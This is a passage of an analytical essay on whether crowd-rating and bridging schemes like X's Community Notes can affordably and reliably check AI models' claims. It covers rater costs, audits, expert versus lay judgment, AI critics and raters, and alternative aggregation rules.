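Each displayed AI note in Purnell's data took 304 ratings, so displaying 1,000 corrections a day would take 304,000 ratings a day. The study's file contains 35,521,327 ratings over the 204 days from September 1, 2025 to March 23, 2026, or about 174,000 a day. If every rater on X worked only on AI notes, they could produce about 570 corrections a day. X displayed about 200 notes a day in that period, because most ratings went to human-written notes, which needed about three times as many ratings per displayed note.

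The file may be incomplete. Purnell gives a total of 423,915 notes, but the study's monthly counts add up to 471,594. The whole difference is in human-written notes, so it doesn't affect the figure of 304. The ratings listed for AI and human notes also add up to 1.9 million fewer than the file's total.

Other data suggest that the daily estimate is about right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted 135 million ratings up to March 2025, and Andreou and Sirivianos found 212.9 million in a release from June 2026. That is an increase of 160,000 to 170,000 a day, although the two releases may have omitted different ratings. Even if Purnell's file were missing a tenth of the ratings, the true volume would be about 193,000 a day, far below 304,000.

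The figure of 304 ratings per displayed note also still seems realistic. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer got notes displayed on about 130 posts a day in June 2026 while using 22 percent of all ratings. If the total was still 174,000 ratings a day, each displayed note took about 295 ratings.

At 1.5 minutes each, 304,000 ratings take 7,600 hours. Paying raters $15 an hour would cost $114,000 a day, or about $42 million a year. Each displayed correction would cost $114, slightly more than two hours of a fact-checker's work at Purnell's rate of $55.11 an hour. Purnell's estimate of the savings from AI notes subtracts rater time only when raters called a note unnecessary, and treats time spent on successful notes as a productive investment. That may be reasonable for volunteers, but a company paying a panel would have to count all the time its raters spent.

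Forethought estimates that AI can handle one tweet, including drafting any note, for roughly 1 to 10 cents. A human panel of 40 would cost 150 to 1,500 times as much, so cheaper AI writing does little to make human checking affordable.

A random audit is much cheaper. If a panel would reject about 5 percent of a model's claims, a sample of about 1,825 claims would estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. With 40 ratings per claim, the audit takes 73,000 ratings and costs about $27,000. Monthly audits would cost about $330,000 a year. The audit would measure how often people reject the model's claims, though, so experts would still have to check how often the panel is right. Technical claims would also take longer than 1.5 minutes to judge.

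### Which claims suit a crowd

Agreement between camps means different things for different kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public fact with open sources | The date of a court ruling | A useful check, because raters can open the source |
| Contested framing | A summary of the abortion debate | Evidence that both sides find it fair, but not of who is right |
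| Specialist work | A drug interaction or a step in a proof | Little, unless raters know the field |
| Unverifiable report | An AI agent's statement that it tested some code | Almost nothing without a record of what it did |

Developers can make more claims checkable by having the model cite its sources. Forethought suggests placing little trust in AI outputs that lack sources, which would encourage developers to provide them. When an agent reports on its own work, raters can judge only whether the report sounds plausible, so the developer should instead check it against the agent's logs.

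In principle, bridging is best suited to questions whose framing is contested, since the aim is an answer that opponents consider fair. In practice, raters agree more easily on notes about lighter subjects. ISD used an AI classifier and a manual review of 50 notes to estimate that roughly half of the notes rated helpful concerned culture, lifestyle and other "soft news." In Purnell's data, X displayed 22.2 percent of AI-written notes on celebrities and entertainment, compared with 13.2 percent of those on war and conflict.

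A test that needs no raters could screen for bias before the panel sees anything. Forethought describes "flip tests", in which the designer asks the model the same question twice with the organization or ideology switched. If the model treats one side more gently, the designer can then ask the panel which differences matter.

Lay agreement may carry no information about whether a specialist claim is true. Suppose 90 percent of a model's claims about drug interactions are true, and lay raters endorse 80 percent of the true claims and 80 percent of the false ones, because both sound reasonable. A claim that a lay rater endorses is then still 90 percent likely to be true. A single endorsement from a pharmacist who endorses 80 percent of true claims and only 20 percent of false ones would raise that to 97 percent.

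Adding more lay raters can make the majority's judgment less accurate. If each of 41 raters independently has a 60 percent chance of judging a claim correctly, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If a common misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40 percent, the majority is right about 10 percent of the time.

*The power of low correlations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Community Notes relies on users whose views aren't highly correlated. But users with weakly correlated political views can still share a misconception about a drug. For specialist claims, a designer should recruit people who know the field and look for agreement between its opposing sides, such as rival schools of economists.

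### AI critics to help raters

A designer could give lay raters better information instead of recruiting experts. Li and colleagues proposed doing this with a debate between two AIs but didn't test it. The closest experiments that Mohammadi and colleagues review concern note writers. In a 2025 study with more than 800 participants, people who received argumentative feedback from a language model were more likely to write good notes. In another study, pairs of people wrote more helpful notes than individuals did, and diverse pairs did especially well on Republican-leaning posts. These results suggest that criticism improves writing, but not that it helps raters recognize a false claim.

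Reading a debate also takes time. Suppose it lengthens each rating from 1.5 minutes to 5, so the same budget yields 30 percent as many ratings. If the debate raises each rater's chance of being right from 60 to 70 percent, the panel needs about 22 percent as many people to be equally reliable, so the debate is worthwhile. If it raises the chance only to 65 percent, the panel needs about 42 percent as many people, so collecting more ordinary ratings would be better.

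This calculation assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If they all read the same persuasive but wrong critique, they may all make the same mistake. The designer could show different raters critiques from different models, and show some raters no critique at all.

An experiment could compare ordinary ratings with ratings made after a critique or a debate, using claims that experts had already found to be true or false. If the critique or debate helps people spot false claims, approval of false claims should fall more than approval of true ones. If both fall equally, it has only made people more suspicious.

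### Whether AI raters can replace people

Indicator points out that X lets AI accounts write notes but not rate them. AI might still judge some claims well. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Costabile and colleagues simulated crowds using AI agents with varied demographics and political views. The agents classified claims as true or false more accurately and consistently than human crowds did.

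That consistency may partly come from shared errors if the agents run on the same model. Telling one agent to act like a conservative and another like a progressive doesn't give either new knowledge. A designer would need to measure how often the agents make the same mistakes, as well as how often they are right.

Judging whether a claim is true also differs from judging whether a research proposal is sound. Costabile and colleagues' study is therefore weak evidence that AI raters could replace people on specialist work, where lay raters need the most help. Before using AI raters there, a designer should test them on examples that experts in the field have already judged.

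AI ratings can still reduce the number of claims people need to judge in an audit. Suppose an AI rater rejects 6 percent of a million claims. A human panel then judges a random sample and rejects 8 percent of it, while the AI rejects 6 percent of the same sample. The designer adds the 2-point difference to the AI's overall figure. If the AI and the panel agree on 95 percent of the sample, this method needs about a third fewer human-judged claims than an ordinary audit of the same precision. The panel's judgments still determine the final estimate, so the AI's errors don't become the standard.

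Counting AI ratings as votes would also weaken the main reason to use bridging, which is that people trust the judgment of a varied group. A company that replaced that group with simulated people would again be asking the public to trust its software.

### Other rules for combining judgments

Social choice theory offers alternatives to bridging. In the earlier example, 60 annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

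| Method | Answer selected |
|---|---|
| Standard reward training, which follows the Borda count | B |
| Training on the majority's choice in each comparison, known as the Copeland rule | A |
| Maximal lottery | A |
| Several reward models, used in proportion to opinion | A for 60 percent of requests, B for 40 percent |
| Bridging score, if people approve of their top two answers | B |

A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other mix of answers would, on average, win a majority against it. If one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it. If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each of the three has some chance of being picked. Halpern and colleagues report that training a model this way gives the best possible worst-case guarantee on average satisfaction when each annotator makes one comparison. But in the example, the lottery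 gives the larger camp its favorite answer even though the smaller camp ranks that answer last, so it is a poor substitute for bridging when the aim is acceptance by both sides.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth method, which trains several reward models so that the share of models preferring one answer to another matches the share of annotators who do. A small set of models can come close to matching the annotators, and the method doesn't require records of who gave which rating. The system can then show several viewpoints, combine them or choose one at random, with a probability proportional to its support.

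Showing several viewpoints is useful when people disagree about how to frame an issue, because users can see the disagreement. It doesn't suit factual claims, because a wrong date is still wrong if 40 percent of annotators believe it and the system gives it to 40 percent of users.

Near-identical answers can distort these methods. Adding three paraphrases of B was enough to put A first under standard reward training. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. If each of the four versions of B gets a quarter of the normal weight, B's average win rate is about 65 percent and A's is 60, so B comes first again. They proved that their method limits the effect of adding a close copy. They also tested it on AI-generated answers to one prompt, with AI annotators, and found that duplicates affected the standard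 method significantly more than theirs.

The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly, which is often untrue for factual claims. "Take 50 mg" and "take 500 mg" are almost the same text, but one may be safe and the other dangerous. A system for checking claims should compare numbers, names and negations before it treats two claims as duplicates.

Bridging also needs protection against duplicate claims. The scoring model fits its line of disagreement to all the ratings at once, so 5,000 versions of one vaccine claim could make that line mostly reflect disagreement about vaccines. They would also use up raters' time. Grouping claims with the same meaning before anyone rates them would address both problems.

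Whichever rule a designer chooses, the published verdict should come from actual ratings. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model of limited form can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The model has to fit many comparisons with the same few parameters, so it may get the unanimous one wrong in order to fit the rest.

### The case for bridging and the case against it

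The best argument for bridging is that people may accept its verdicts. ISD found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes, and that even users whose posts received corrections often support the program. ISD credits the collaborative design, the explanations and the modest label, which says that readers "added context they thought people might want to know."

Another advantage of bridging is openness. X publishes its notes and ratings, and a check on AI answers could similarly publish the restated claims and anonymous ratings without releasing any conversations. Outsiders could then recalculate the verdicts and look for manipulation.

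Bridging also prevents the largest faction from deciding the outcome by numbers alone. If most of a panel admired a particular AI company, their support would not be enough to get its model's claims approved. Few other ways of collecting public feedback offer this protection.

The main argument against bridging is that there may be a trade-off between trust and coverage. ISD suggests that people might trust Community Notes less if notes appeared more often on controversial posts. This hypothesis can now be tested because AI writers have increased the number of displayed notes. Researchers could survey the same people repeatedly to see whether their trust falls as they see more notes on divisive subjects.

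Volunteers may also lose interest. Excluding notes that defended a post, Indicator found that the share of notes X published fell from 13.1 percent in March 2024 to 8.2 percent in May 2025. Its analysis suggests that having a note published encourages people to write more. A panel that checks AI answers could pay people to stay, but it would then cost about as much as professional fact-checking and still lack specialist knowledge.

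The most serious risk is that a company exploits the panel's credibility. If the company chooses which claims the panel sees, it can submit easy ones and advertise the high approval rate. A separate organization should therefore draw the sample of claims, recruit the raters and publish the results, including how many claims the panel couldn't judge.
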